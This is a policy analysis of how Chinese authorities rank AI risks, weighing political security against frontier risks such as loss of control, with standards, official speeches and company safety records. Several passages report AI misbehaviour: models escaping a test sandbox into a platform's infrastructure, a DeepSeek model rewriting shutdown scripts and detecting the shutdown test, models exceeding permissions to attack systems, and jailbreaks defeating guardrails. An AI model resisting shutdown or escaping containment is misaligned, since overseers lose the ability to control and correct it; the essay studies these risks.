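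The standards record supports them on speed, but less clearly on loss of control. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Labelling helps people recognise fake images and helps the authorities trace them, but it does not affect whether anyone can switch a model off. It is also much easier to standardise, because an inspector can see whether a video has a label, while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to resist control. The early progress on labelling may therefore reflect how easy it is to standardise as well as political priority.

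Work on grading has been slower. TC260 invited organisations to help draft the standard ten days after releasing version 2.0, and published the draft about ten months later. The draft's appendix lists risks to cyber systems, information, the physical world and cognition, as well as derivative and ethical risks. As a recommended standard, it would not bind companies by itself, but China Briefing expects regulators to use it as a benchmark and thinks state-owned companies may require it in tenders before any law does.

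Emergency planning has moved further. TC260 issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI in September 2025, following a draft in December 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and backdoors. A company that had practised for these incidents would be better prepared to cut off an escaping model, even if it had never planned for an escape.

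Zhang and colleagues also point to the national emergency response plan of February 2025, which lists AI *anquan* incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. The entry shows that officials can imagine an AI incident serious enough for the emergency system, but AI *anquan* is so broad that it could also refer to a large data leak or a wave of fake news. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophes.

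TC260 is now writing more detailed guidance by sector. It issued general principles for the security of AI applications in January 2026 and a companion guide on ethics in May. In July, it asked for help with documents on finance, healthcare and broadcasting. The sector guidance should make a bank's loan model or a hospital's diagnostic tool safer. But like lawmaking by sector, it does not settle who should test the general-purpose models these tools are built on.

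Zhang and colleagues propose to fill this gap by requiring frontier safety policies, in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities to test for, what result counts as a warning and how to respond. For example, a lab might commit to testing every few weeks whether its newest model can copy itself to another server. If it could, the lab would keep the model off the internet and delay its release until new safeguards had passed the same test. These steps fit the preparation and monitoring stages that TC260 already uses for emergencies. Zhang and colleagues see the numerical pass marks in the chatbot standard as evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to set measurable safety requirements. But a test for loss of control must also work on a model that has an incentive to hide its abilities, which is unlikely to be a problem when testing a chatbot with questions about subversion.

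## How Party leaders and the security ministry rank AI risks

TC260 is a technical committee, and both ministers and companies can ignore its framework. Officials have to heed texts from higher up: Xi's speeches, readouts of the meetings he chairs, Central Committee decisions and five-year plans. These texts rarely contain more than a few sentences on AI and do not openly rank its risks. Readers have to infer an order from where a sentence on AI appears, what surrounds it and what it requires officials to do, and these clues often conflict.

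### The commission's tasks in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the CNSC, and the official readout listed five tasks for national security work: safeguarding political security, improving the security governance of network data and AI, speeding up work on a system for monitoring and warning of risks, developing national security law, and strengthening national security education. AI thus came directly after political security, which the doctrine treats as the root of national security.

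The readout is good evidence that the commission considered network data and AI urgent, since they were the only specific concern it singled out besides politics. The last three tasks are general tools that serve every field. The readout is poor evidence, however, of which AI risk seemed urgent. The commission may have seen AI mainly as a threat to the Party, and the timing gives this some support, because the CAC had published its draft content rules for chatbots in April. But the readout does not connect the task on politics to the one on network data and AI.

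At the same meeting, Xi called for "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the Party's term for preparing for the worst case and setting limits that nobody may cross. He applied the term to national security as a whole, and the readout gives no example involving AI, but an official worried about losing control of AI could cite it.

### Two clauses in different chapters

The Central Committee was more specific in July 2024, when its Third Plenum adopted a long decision on reform. The decision mentions AI in three places. One is a list of strategic industries that the state wants to develop. The other two concern regulation and appear in separate chapters.

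The first regulatory clause, in the chapter on culture under comprehensive internet governance, calls for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI. It follows a sentence on managing news propaganda and online opinion together. The second, in the chapter on national security under public safety, calls for a supervision system for AI *anquan* (人工智能安全监管制度). It comes after sentences on workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity.

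The Party's leaders would not have needed the second clause if they regarded AI risk as a branch of ideological risk. The clause is listed with dangers that kill people without anyone intending to overthrow the state, and loss of control would fit better there than among cultural policies. But the clause does not name any AI risk, and it directly follows words about cybersecurity in the same sentence. A supervision system that dealt only with hacked models and leaked data would satisfy it.

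The Central Committee gave officials until 2029 to complete the decision's reforms, so the lack of a general AI law in 2026 doesn't yet mean they have dropped the second clause. Officials were further along with the content clause because the CAC's chatbot rules were already in force.

The decision also treats AI, indirectly, as a means of protecting the state. The national security chapter calls for technology to "empower" national security, and Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* quotes this line as the basis for using AI in security work. An agency that wants AI for surveillance or intelligence can therefore cite the same chapter as an agency that wants to restrain AI.

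### A year of Politburo texts

The national emergency plan of February 2025 includes an entry on AI *anquan* incidents. Even if that entry is broad, officials can now prepare for such incidents without first having to justify doing so.

The Politburo held a group study session on AI on 25 April. At these sessions, an expert lectures and Xi then sets out the leadership's position. Xi spoke mostly about catching up. In Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he begins with the state's ability to mobilise resources nationwide, self-reliance and practical applications. Zhu also quotes him telling officials to face the gaps squarely and redouble their efforts. Later in the readout, Xi described AI's risks as unprecedented and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

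Xi had already used that last phrase at an earlier Politburo session on AI, in October 2018, so it was not a response to newer, more capable models. At that session he also called for studying and preventing AI's potential risks in order to protect the people's interests and national security. A theory article in the People's Daily still quoted this call in June 2026, and opened by describing AI as a "key variable" (关键变量) for national security. Chinese statutes also use "controllable" for technology that foreigners cannot cut off, so the word does not necessarily refer to human control over AI.

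On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held another study session, this time on the "online ecosystem" (网络生态), meaning the content and conduct people encounter online. Xi said that governing it mattered for national development and security and for the people's immediate interests. A review of the following year in the CAC's magazine describes AI as both a new tool for this work and a new test of it. The dangers it lists are explosive spread, covert mobilisation and precisely targeted infiltration, all of which are at least partly political concerns.

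Ranking AI risks only from texts about AI can understate the Party's concern about ideology. The Party has a large separate literature on propaganda and the internet, which predates chatbots and now covers what they produce. Leaders can leave ideology out of a speech on AI because they deal with it in other speeches. Loss of control has no such older literature, so if leaders don't mention it when they talk about AI, they probably don't mention it at all.

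### The Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, spreads AI even more widely. The Central Committee's October 2025 proposals, on which the government based the plan, discuss AI mostly in a passage on building a digital China. The passage promotes "AI Plus", which *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes as a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. A sentence on AI laws and ethics follows. The national security chapter lists AI third among emerging fields in which China needs stronger capabilities, after networks and data and before biology, ecology and nuclear matters.

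This order, like that of the doctrine's twenty fields, is more likely to reflect subject matter than level of danger, since the same regulator mostly handles networks, data and AI.

The final plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, has separate provisions for related problems. According to the CAC's magazine, it calls for lasting mechanisms to govern the online ecosystem. A commentary republished by the financial portal 中金在线 describes a separate part on cybersecurity that covers the protection of critical infrastructure, security reviews and assessments of cloud services. Officials with different worries about AI can each cite part of the plan in support. For the security minister, that part is the reforms of the national security system. Caixin introduced his September article on AI governance with a line about carrying out those reforms in full.

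### Xi on human control

Xi went further on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控), according to Xinhua. He also called for keeping AI under human control at all times. The proposed laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response are almost the same as in April 2025, but their stated purpose has changed. The earlier term "controllable" left open who controls AI and what might prevent them from doing so, whereas "under human control" is much harder to read as a demand for domestic chips.

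Xi has more authority than any other Chinese official, so his statement is the best evidence that the leadership itself now counts loss of control among the risks of AI. But he was addressing foreign governments, and leaders can tell an international audience things they do not expect officials at home to act on. China had also already used the phrase about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

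State media's treatment of the speech is therefore informative. In a commentary two days later, Xinhua warned of AI escaping control and turning against human welfare, but its examples of what might go wrong if people ignored the risks were biased algorithms, information cocoons and misuse of data. In December, Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, quoted Xi's line in the People's Daily for a domestic audience. In the article, which has no section on ideology, he listed the loss of control of AI systems among the causes of derivative risks and proposed close monitoring, audit trails and a human backstop for high-risk systems.

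An August commentary by Meng Fanzhe in the People's Daily discussed a more concrete case. OpenAI had admitted that some of its models broke out of isolation during an internal safety test and entered the infrastructure of an open-source AI platform. Meng described the models as having lost control and argued that governance had not kept pace. He also used the case to promote Chinese technology, noting that the platform's engineers used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 because safeguards on several closed models blocked the analysis of attack code. State media have an obvious reason to discuss loss of control when the escaped models are American. Their interest in the risk would be more convincing if they gave as much space to a Chinese failure.

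### Chen Yixin's six risks

Two months after Xi's speech, Chen, the minister of state security, gave a very different list of AI dangers in an article in the CAC's magazine. The article was published on 13 September 2026, a day before TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

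Chen began with eight points drawn from Xi's statements. In Cowhig's translation, the first treats AI as a strategic industry. The second makes innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline, and the third asks that AI serve the well-being of all humanity. He then set out six risks, which the finance portal 金融界 reprinted in Chinese:

| Order | What AI affects | Who or what causes the harm | Chen's examples |
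|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | Deepfakes, mass-produced political rumours, automated accounts |
| 2 | Cyberattack and defence | Some countries and organisations | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber; attacks on critical infrastructure |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies; careless users in China | Data mining, profiling, sensitive data typed into foreign AI products |
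| 4 | Balance of technology | "Certain countries" with a lead in AI | Entity lists, export controls, closed ecosystems |
| 5 | Social governance | The technology itself, and laws that lag behind it | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability |
| 6 | Warfare | Armed forces with better algorithms | AI in the US and Israeli conflict with Iran |

Under political security, Chen wrote that AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June 2026 and processed over 140 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The average is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, roughly the length of two long novels. Few people read that much, so a large share must come from companies and automated agents. The user count is a better measure of how many people AI-generated rumours could reach through these products, but it is still indirect because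 people also see such rumours on social media.

He describes the political danger as foreign and domestic enemies using AI to wage "public opinion war" and "cognitive war" cheaply and on a large scale. He says this directly threatens political, institutional and ideological security. The passage does not mention chatbots that give forbidden opinions without being asked, which is the problem that the CAC's filing rules mainly address.

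The second risk is a frontier risk. Chen wrote that two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and AI systems fight each other. He added that some attackers can already find flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and complete complex hacking tasks automatically. He placed this risk immediately after ideology and ahead of spying, his own ministry's traditional business.

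### Where loss of control would fit

Loss of control does not appear in the six headings or in Chen's explanations of them. He comes closest in the third, on open-source agents such as the one nicknamed "Lobster" (龙虾), which became popular in China in early 2026. He warned that someone could remotely take over an agent's device permissions. The owner would then lose control to another person, without the agent having to resist anyone.

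The gap may exist because an intelligence service looks for adversaries, and an AI system that disables its own shutdown script involves no foreign sponsor to expose and no theft. In five of the six risks in the table, the harm comes from people, usually foreigners. Only the fifth risk concerns problems in the technology itself, and there Chen wrote about bias, privacy and liability.

Chen wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wants more research into chips, software and AI trends, and faster legislation on AI research, development, application and oversight. The newspaper's summary of his proposals does not explicitly mention loss of control.

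The measures could still help with it. A law that covered research would apply to models still inside a lab, which the CAC's chatbot rules exempt until the lab offers them to the public. A supervision platform could collect reports of agents that evaded their operators as well as cyberattacks. Whether either measure helps depends on what the drafters tell companies to look for. If the drafters followed Chen's list, companies would look first for hostile users.

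The six risks are stronger evidence about the ministry than the eight opening points, because Chen had to choose his own examples for the risks. The opening points restate Xi's positions, which by September included keeping AI under human control. If Chen repeated that phrase among them, he was following Xi, as any minister would.

### The ministry's earlier lists

Political security has not always come first in the ministry's lists of AI risks. In November 2023 the ministry published an article on AI and national security. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a law firm's summary of the article, lists data theft first, then cyberattack, economic security and military security, and then "other risks". Political security is not among the four specific risks listed.

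The 2023 and 2026 lists overlap most clearly on data theft, cyberattack and military use. In 2026 Chen put cyberattack ahead of data theft, and there was good reason to do so because models had become much better at hacking. He also added technological monopoly and social governance. It is harder to explain by events why political security moved up, because deepfakes and automated accounts were already familiar in 2023.

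Chen's other articles are of little help in explaining the order of his 2026 list. His 2024 anniversary essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, had already ranked political security highest, so the first item on the list was predictable. Liu reports in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen, in an earlier article for the CAC's magazine, warned of cyberattack, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven cognitive warfare, and described online rumours as the most prevalent hazard.

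In September 2025 he wrote for the magazine again, accusing certain countries of suppressing China's technology industry. Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, reports that he called such actions the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity. A year later a similar complaint came fourth among his AI risks. He may have changed his mind, or the difference may reflect the change of subject, since a trade restriction can do more lasting damage to a country's network industry than to its defences against rumours. He also may not have meant the AI list as a ranking, so the move from first to fourth may not mean that he considered the risk less serious.

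### What the order of a list can show

A list from the CAC is a useful comparison, because it appeared only twelve days before Chen's article. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told state television on 1 September 2026 that AI faced five main risks. As given in 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a short news item, they were:

1. technical weaknesses that make AI output unreliable
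2. leaps in capability that upset existing security methods, with "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) emerging
3. rapidly changing applications
4. misuse that harms social order and ethics
5. technological hegemony

None of these headings mentions political security, although the fourth could include political rumours. This is surprising because the CAC polices political speech online. Chen's list is closer to what readers might expect from the CAC.

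Part of the difference between Wang and Chen comes from their jobs, since each described the dangers that their own staff would have to deal with. Wang's bureau handles cybersecurity, while other parts of the CAC handle content. She was also speaking at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week, which was about technical risks. Chen runs an intelligence service that is responsible for political security, and he was explaining how to apply the doctrine.

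A third official, Hu Naying, emphasised a different risk. She works on AI safety governance at CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry that tests AI models. In an October article for Xinhua's daily newspaper, she argued that AI risk was extending from harmful content to models that exceed their authority. CAICT had reproduced this behaviour under certain test conditions, in which some frontier models went beyond their permissions and attacked real systems. She added that this did not prove AI was generally out of control.

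Party custom also makes the order in which a minister lists risks weaker evidence of what the minister worries about most, because it demands that political security come first. If 19 out of 20 ministers who worry most about propaganda would list political security first, and 18 out of 20 who privately worry more about cyberattack would do the same out of custom, then seeing it listed first reveals little about which kind of minister wrote the list. A reader who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should raise the probability that the minister worries most about propaganda only from 50 to about 51 percent.

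A reader can learn much more from a departure from custom. If half of the officials who took loss of control seriously would place it second in a list like Wang's, but only one in ten of the others would, the same reader should go from 50 to about 83 percent confident that Wang takes the risk seriously. These numbers are invented, and Wang's words may reflect a drafting committee's views more than her own, but the comparison explains why her second item deserves more attention than Chen's first.

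A risk's absence from a list means little if the author had no reason to think of it or if someone else covers the subject. Chen had reasons to think of loss of control, since Xi had raised it in July and the People's Daily had written about escaping models in August. Its absence from his list of six risks is therefore fair evidence that his ministry does not see it as a main part of its own work. The omission is much weaker evidence that Xi or the Politburo ranks loss of control low, because they may expect the CAC and technical institutes to handle it.

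A risk's prominent place in a list does not show how much weight it carries. In Chen's headings, AI affects political security "systemically" but changes warfare, the last item, "fundamentally" (根本性). The second word contains *genben*, the term the doctrine uses for the rank of political security, so a ranking based on wording would put warfare first. The adverbs are not a sound basis for ranking his risks, but position alone is hardly more reliable, because Chen gives no rule for the order.

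Speeches and articles are stronger evidence of how officials rank AI risks when they come with a duty, a budget or a deadline, because these commit resources, unlike a change of wording.

One such duty is in preparation. According to Meng's August commentary, the authorities have commissioned a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for AI agents (《智能体应用安全基本要求》), the systems most likely to exceed their permissions. If the drafters require proof that an agent cannot disable its own stop control, Xi's sentence on human control will gain legal force. They could instead write a standard about leaked data and forbidden output, and cite Chen's list in support.

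## Whether the ranking pushes frontier risks down

The drafters of the agent standard could require both a working stop control and a filter for forbidden output, since the two do not conflict. The high rank of political security harms frontier safety only if it takes something away from it, such as regulators' time or a lab's budget. Call the suspicion that it does the displacement argument. It has four steps:

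1. Political security ranks first among China's security goals.
2. The state judges officials and companies by how well they protect it.
3. Attention, staff and testing capacity are limited.
4. Frontier risks therefore get whatever is left.

### Rank, incentives and capacity

Officials assert the first step themselves, but a ranking doesn't determine how resources are divided. Under strict priority, a lab would keep assigning testers to political content for as long as they could find one more forbidden answer, whereas under the precondition reading it could move on once its chatbot was safe enough for the Party. The filing rules are closer to the precondition reading because they set pass marks. A model that refuses 97 percent of the questions it should refuse doesn't get a better score by reaching 99. A cautious company will still aim higher, since one embarrassing answer after launch can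 bring in the regulators.

The evidence on incentives is strong for companies, which cannot launch a public chatbot without a filing that requires no frontier tests. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that July's World AI Conference, reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. A lab with that attitude will test what the rules cover, which is mostly the content of its model's answers. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, found in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

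The evidence is thinner for officials, though their incentive to focus on political content is easy to see. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting the Party can reach a regulator's superiors the same afternoon, while a lab's failure to run a pathogen test leaves nothing so visible to report.

The claim about limited capacity is weaker than it looks. Checking by hand the 4,000 training items and 1,600 answers in the chatbot standard would take one person about 93 hours, at a minute each. Filtering the rest of the training data and watching a live service take far more work, but the people who do that work could not test for pathogens, which requires biologists. Content control competes with frontier testing mainly for money and managers' attention, and that attention does seem to be scarce. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how companies manage AI *anquan*, CAICT observes that large companies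 usually put the subject under one business department, which then struggles to coordinate research, legal and IT staff across the group.

Hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts, crowded frontier questions out of CAICT's own tests for a while. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included items on a model's appetite for power and its hostility to humanity, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination. That fault annoys paying customers, and politics had no obvious part in the change. CAICT widened the benchmark again in February 2026, and it now includes frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Another state-led benchmark, described in Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), also covers problems such as data leaks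 and hallucinations.

In a November 2025 report, CAICT suggested setting priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. It rated loss of control over AI with general, human-level abilities "medium-low priority", because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely soon. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium, because they are likely even though they do less damage. An analyst with no interest in protecting the Party could have produced the same order in 2025. That order is harder to defend now that CAICT has itself reproduced cases of models exceeding their permissions and attacking real systems, as Hu Naying wrote in October 2026.

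### What Chinese developers test and publish

If frontier risks get only the attention left over from higher-ranked risks, Chinese companies would do little frontier testing, and the public record is mostly consistent with this. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to 31 of the models, including nine whose results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

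These figures are better evidence of how much testing is published than of how much is done. Companies must run content tests before they file a chatbot, so many of the 813 models have probably been through a safety test whose results nobody published. Companies may also have tested for frontier risks without publishing the results. The count also gives a minor variant from 2022 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026.

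The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies in more depth. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine developers across 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies from A to F. In the table, "risk assessment" covers testing for dangerous capabilities, "current harms" largely covers how models behave on safety benchmarks and in real incidents, and "existential safety" covers plans for controlling far more capable systems.

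| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba received tolerable grades for what their models do now and failing grades for finding out what they could do, as the displacement argument predicts. Meta and xAI have the opposite profile. But the overall grades count against the argument. Mistral and xAI both scored below Z.ai and Alibaba even though they do not work under China's doctrine, so a company can evidently neglect frontier safety without being distracted by censorship.

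The panel's reviewers thought the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own safety leadership, so Chinese regulation seems to have raised the grades. But they also complained that the companies left everything else to the government, which amounted to "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI. None of the three had published a safety framework. However, the panel could grade only what companies disclosed, and of the three only Z.ai answered the institute's survey.

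In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments on frontier safety had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

The record has improved since the institute stopped collecting evidence. In August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as close to US systems in cyberattack. The company held back the weights because of the cyber risk, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on how far Moonshot's Kimi models help with cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry now finds it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

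DeepSeek, which had just failed the index, commissioned an outside assessment from Concordia AI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without added guardrails and compared it with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessment covered cyberattack, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, but did not test political content separately.

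The testers found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. Its ability to copy or improve itself was limited. However, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. The model often showed signs of detecting the shutdown test, so these rates may not hold in ordinary use. The report came out on 26 November. If "0813" stands for 13 August, that was more than three months after the model's version date, which is late for anyone deciding whether to release it.

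Researchers outside the companies have been doing this work for longer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory for cyberattack, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, among other risks. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Counts from two months are weak evidence of a trend, and most of the research groups are at universities, which don't decide what companies release.

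Political security held the same rank throughout this period. Its rank may help explain why Chinese companies started frontier testing late, but it cannot explain why they have begun to do more of it.

### An AI beyond the Party's control

The opposing argument starts from Sheehan and Singer's observation that an AI beyond human control is also beyond the Party's control. Such a system might leak state secrets, flood social media or switch off a power grid, and no censor or police officer could order it to stop. A leadership that puts its own control first should therefore be unusually keen to prevent this. On this view, preventing loss of control is part of political security and need not compete with it.

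The argument is attractive because it requires no goodwill. Even leaders who cared nothing for humanity's survival would have a motive to act. But they would act on it only if they believed in the danger. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that US companies talk about. An official who shares Xu's doubt can rank the Party's control above everything else and still see no urgent need to address frontier risks.

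The motive also applies more strongly to some frontier risks than to others. A man-made epidemic in China would threaten the Party, as Covid-19 did, but a terrorist group using a Chinese model to attack a distant country would threaten the Party's hold on power much less. If a model followed instructions to help a state agency break into foreign networks, there would be no loss of control.

It is also unclear what leaders mean by control. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech says it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment, meaning whether a system's goals match what people intended. An official who understands control as the Party's hold over companies will ask for licences and loyal managers, neither of which would keep a model from editing its shutdown script.

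Treating loss of control as a political threat could make it harder to manage. An engineer who reports that a national champion's model has resisted its operators might be treated like the doctor Wuhan police reprimanded in January 2020. Frontier safety depends on such reports, and people report less when the subject is politically sensitive.

### What carries over from content control

The complementarity argument is also a practical one, because China already licenses chatbots, tests them and monitors what they produce, and regulators could use the same tools for frontier risks. How many of these tools would work depends on how much testing what a model can do differs from testing what it says.

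If a tester asks a model for help growing a dangerous virus and the model declines, it passes a content test. The same refusal leaves a capability test without a result, because that test measures how much the model could help someone who got around the refusal. The tester has to defeat the refusals, perhaps by using a version of the model trained without them, then give the model tools and compare its advice with an expert's. This requires biologists, computing power and permission to make the model temporarily more dangerous, while a content test requires a question bank and a rule book.

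| Built for content control | Use against frontier risks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filing before launch | Regulators can refuse permission | Covers public services in mainland China, not models inside labs |
| Question banks | Check refusals on weapons and malware | Do not measure capability |
| Refusal training and filters | Make misuse harder on the company's own service | Users can strip them from downloaded weights |
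| Logs and incident reports | Show what an agent did | Reviewers used to looking for forbidden words must learn to spot dangerous actions |
| Testing institutes | Have staff, procedures and working relations with labs | Need new specialists and methods |

The DeepSeek assessment gives some idea of how well filters work against frontier risks. Concordia AI attacked the model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals, and adapted them as it went. The attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, and helped most in biology. So a company that has learned to filter political answers can use the same technique against people seeking help with poisoning, as long as they use the company's own service.

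Filters seem to help less when the danger is the model's own conduct. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that began by tracking models from 15 leading developers for risks in cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. If developers were mostly teaching models to refuse more kinds of request, that would explain the split, since refusals don't stop a model from misbehaving while it carries out a permitted task. The platform also tracks American models, so the split isn't evidence that Chinese developers in particular neglect loss of control.

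Testing institutes may be the most useful thing to carry over to frontier risks. In November 2025 CAICT, a state institute, published results from its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, according to AI Safety in China. That is much closer to a frontier test than to a content test. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register models for another round and offered certificates for those it assessed, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration is voluntary, so a company with a worrying model can choose not to take part.

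CAICT still has a lot to learn from abroad. Its 2026 report says the industry's benchmark tests content, data and ethics. For tests of dangerous capability thresholds, the report's examples are the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by US companies, and METR, an American evaluator.

### Growth and competition with the United States

A simpler reason to skip a frontier test is that it takes time and a rival may not run one. On this third view, the pursuit of economic growth and the race with the United States do more than ideology to lower the priority of frontier safety.

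China's open-weight strategy discourages labs from delaying releases. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how Chinese labs attract users by giving models away or selling access cheaply, then use that wide adoption to improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The strategy has helped Chinese labs stay near the frontier despite a shortage of computing power. A lab that holds back its weights for two months of testing risks losing those developers to a competitor.

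The shortage of computing power may also reduce testing directly. Several people who spoke to Asia Society argued that US chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with less computing power for evaluation. They have an interest in saying so because they want the restrictions lifted, but the claim is plausible, since a lab that has to ration its chips will probably put its next training run ahead of testing.

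Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Thorbecke quotes Xu as saying that, because China lags behind, Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace".

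Comparison with other countries favours this view over the displacement argument. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, none of which was acting under a doctrine of political security, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. In some cases they made a pause depend on what competitors did. Within China, some of the most thorough frontier testing comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which answers to the same Party as the companies but depends much less on beating rivals to market. The contrast between the laboratory and the companies is suggestive at best, since the laboratory also has a public research mission that they lack.

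Competition cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Chinese companies test for forbidden content while running the same race. Under competitive pressure, companies cut the work they are free to skip. The ranking of political security matters because it helped decide, years before the current race, which safety work would be compulsory. If this is right, relaxing the content rules would do little for frontier safety, because companies would mostly spend the savings on better models. A compulsory frontier test could help a great deal, even if every content rule stayed in place.

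### Two models and the rules

Two hypothetical models show how uneven the compulsory part is. A company in Shenzhen trains the first, the "compliant model", and plans to publish its weights. The model follows the Party's line on every sensitive subject and refuses crude requests for help making a biological weapon. But if a user presents a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus as a student's experiment, it finds the mistake and explains how to correct it.

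A rival company's model, here called the candid model, refuses to help with pathogens even when skilled attackers try to make it, and it has never interfered with its stop control in repeated tests. It also gives accurate answers about the famine of 1959 to 1961 and the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989.

| Stage | Compliant model | Candid model |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | No pathogen test required | Allowed while the public has no access |
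| Filing a public chatbot | Probably passes | Stopped, unless the company suppresses the answers |
| Publishing the weights | No pathogen test required | Filing rules do not clearly apply, but the company risks punishment over content |
| After release | Company cannot recall the copies | Company must stop the answers on its service, correct the model and report |

The rules stop the candid model at the filing stage, before the public in mainland China can use it. Its maker could probably get it through filing within weeks by adding a filter and doing more training. The public would then have a safe model that avoided parts of Chinese history. If the assessors missed its candid answers, the company would have to deal with them as soon as they were discovered.

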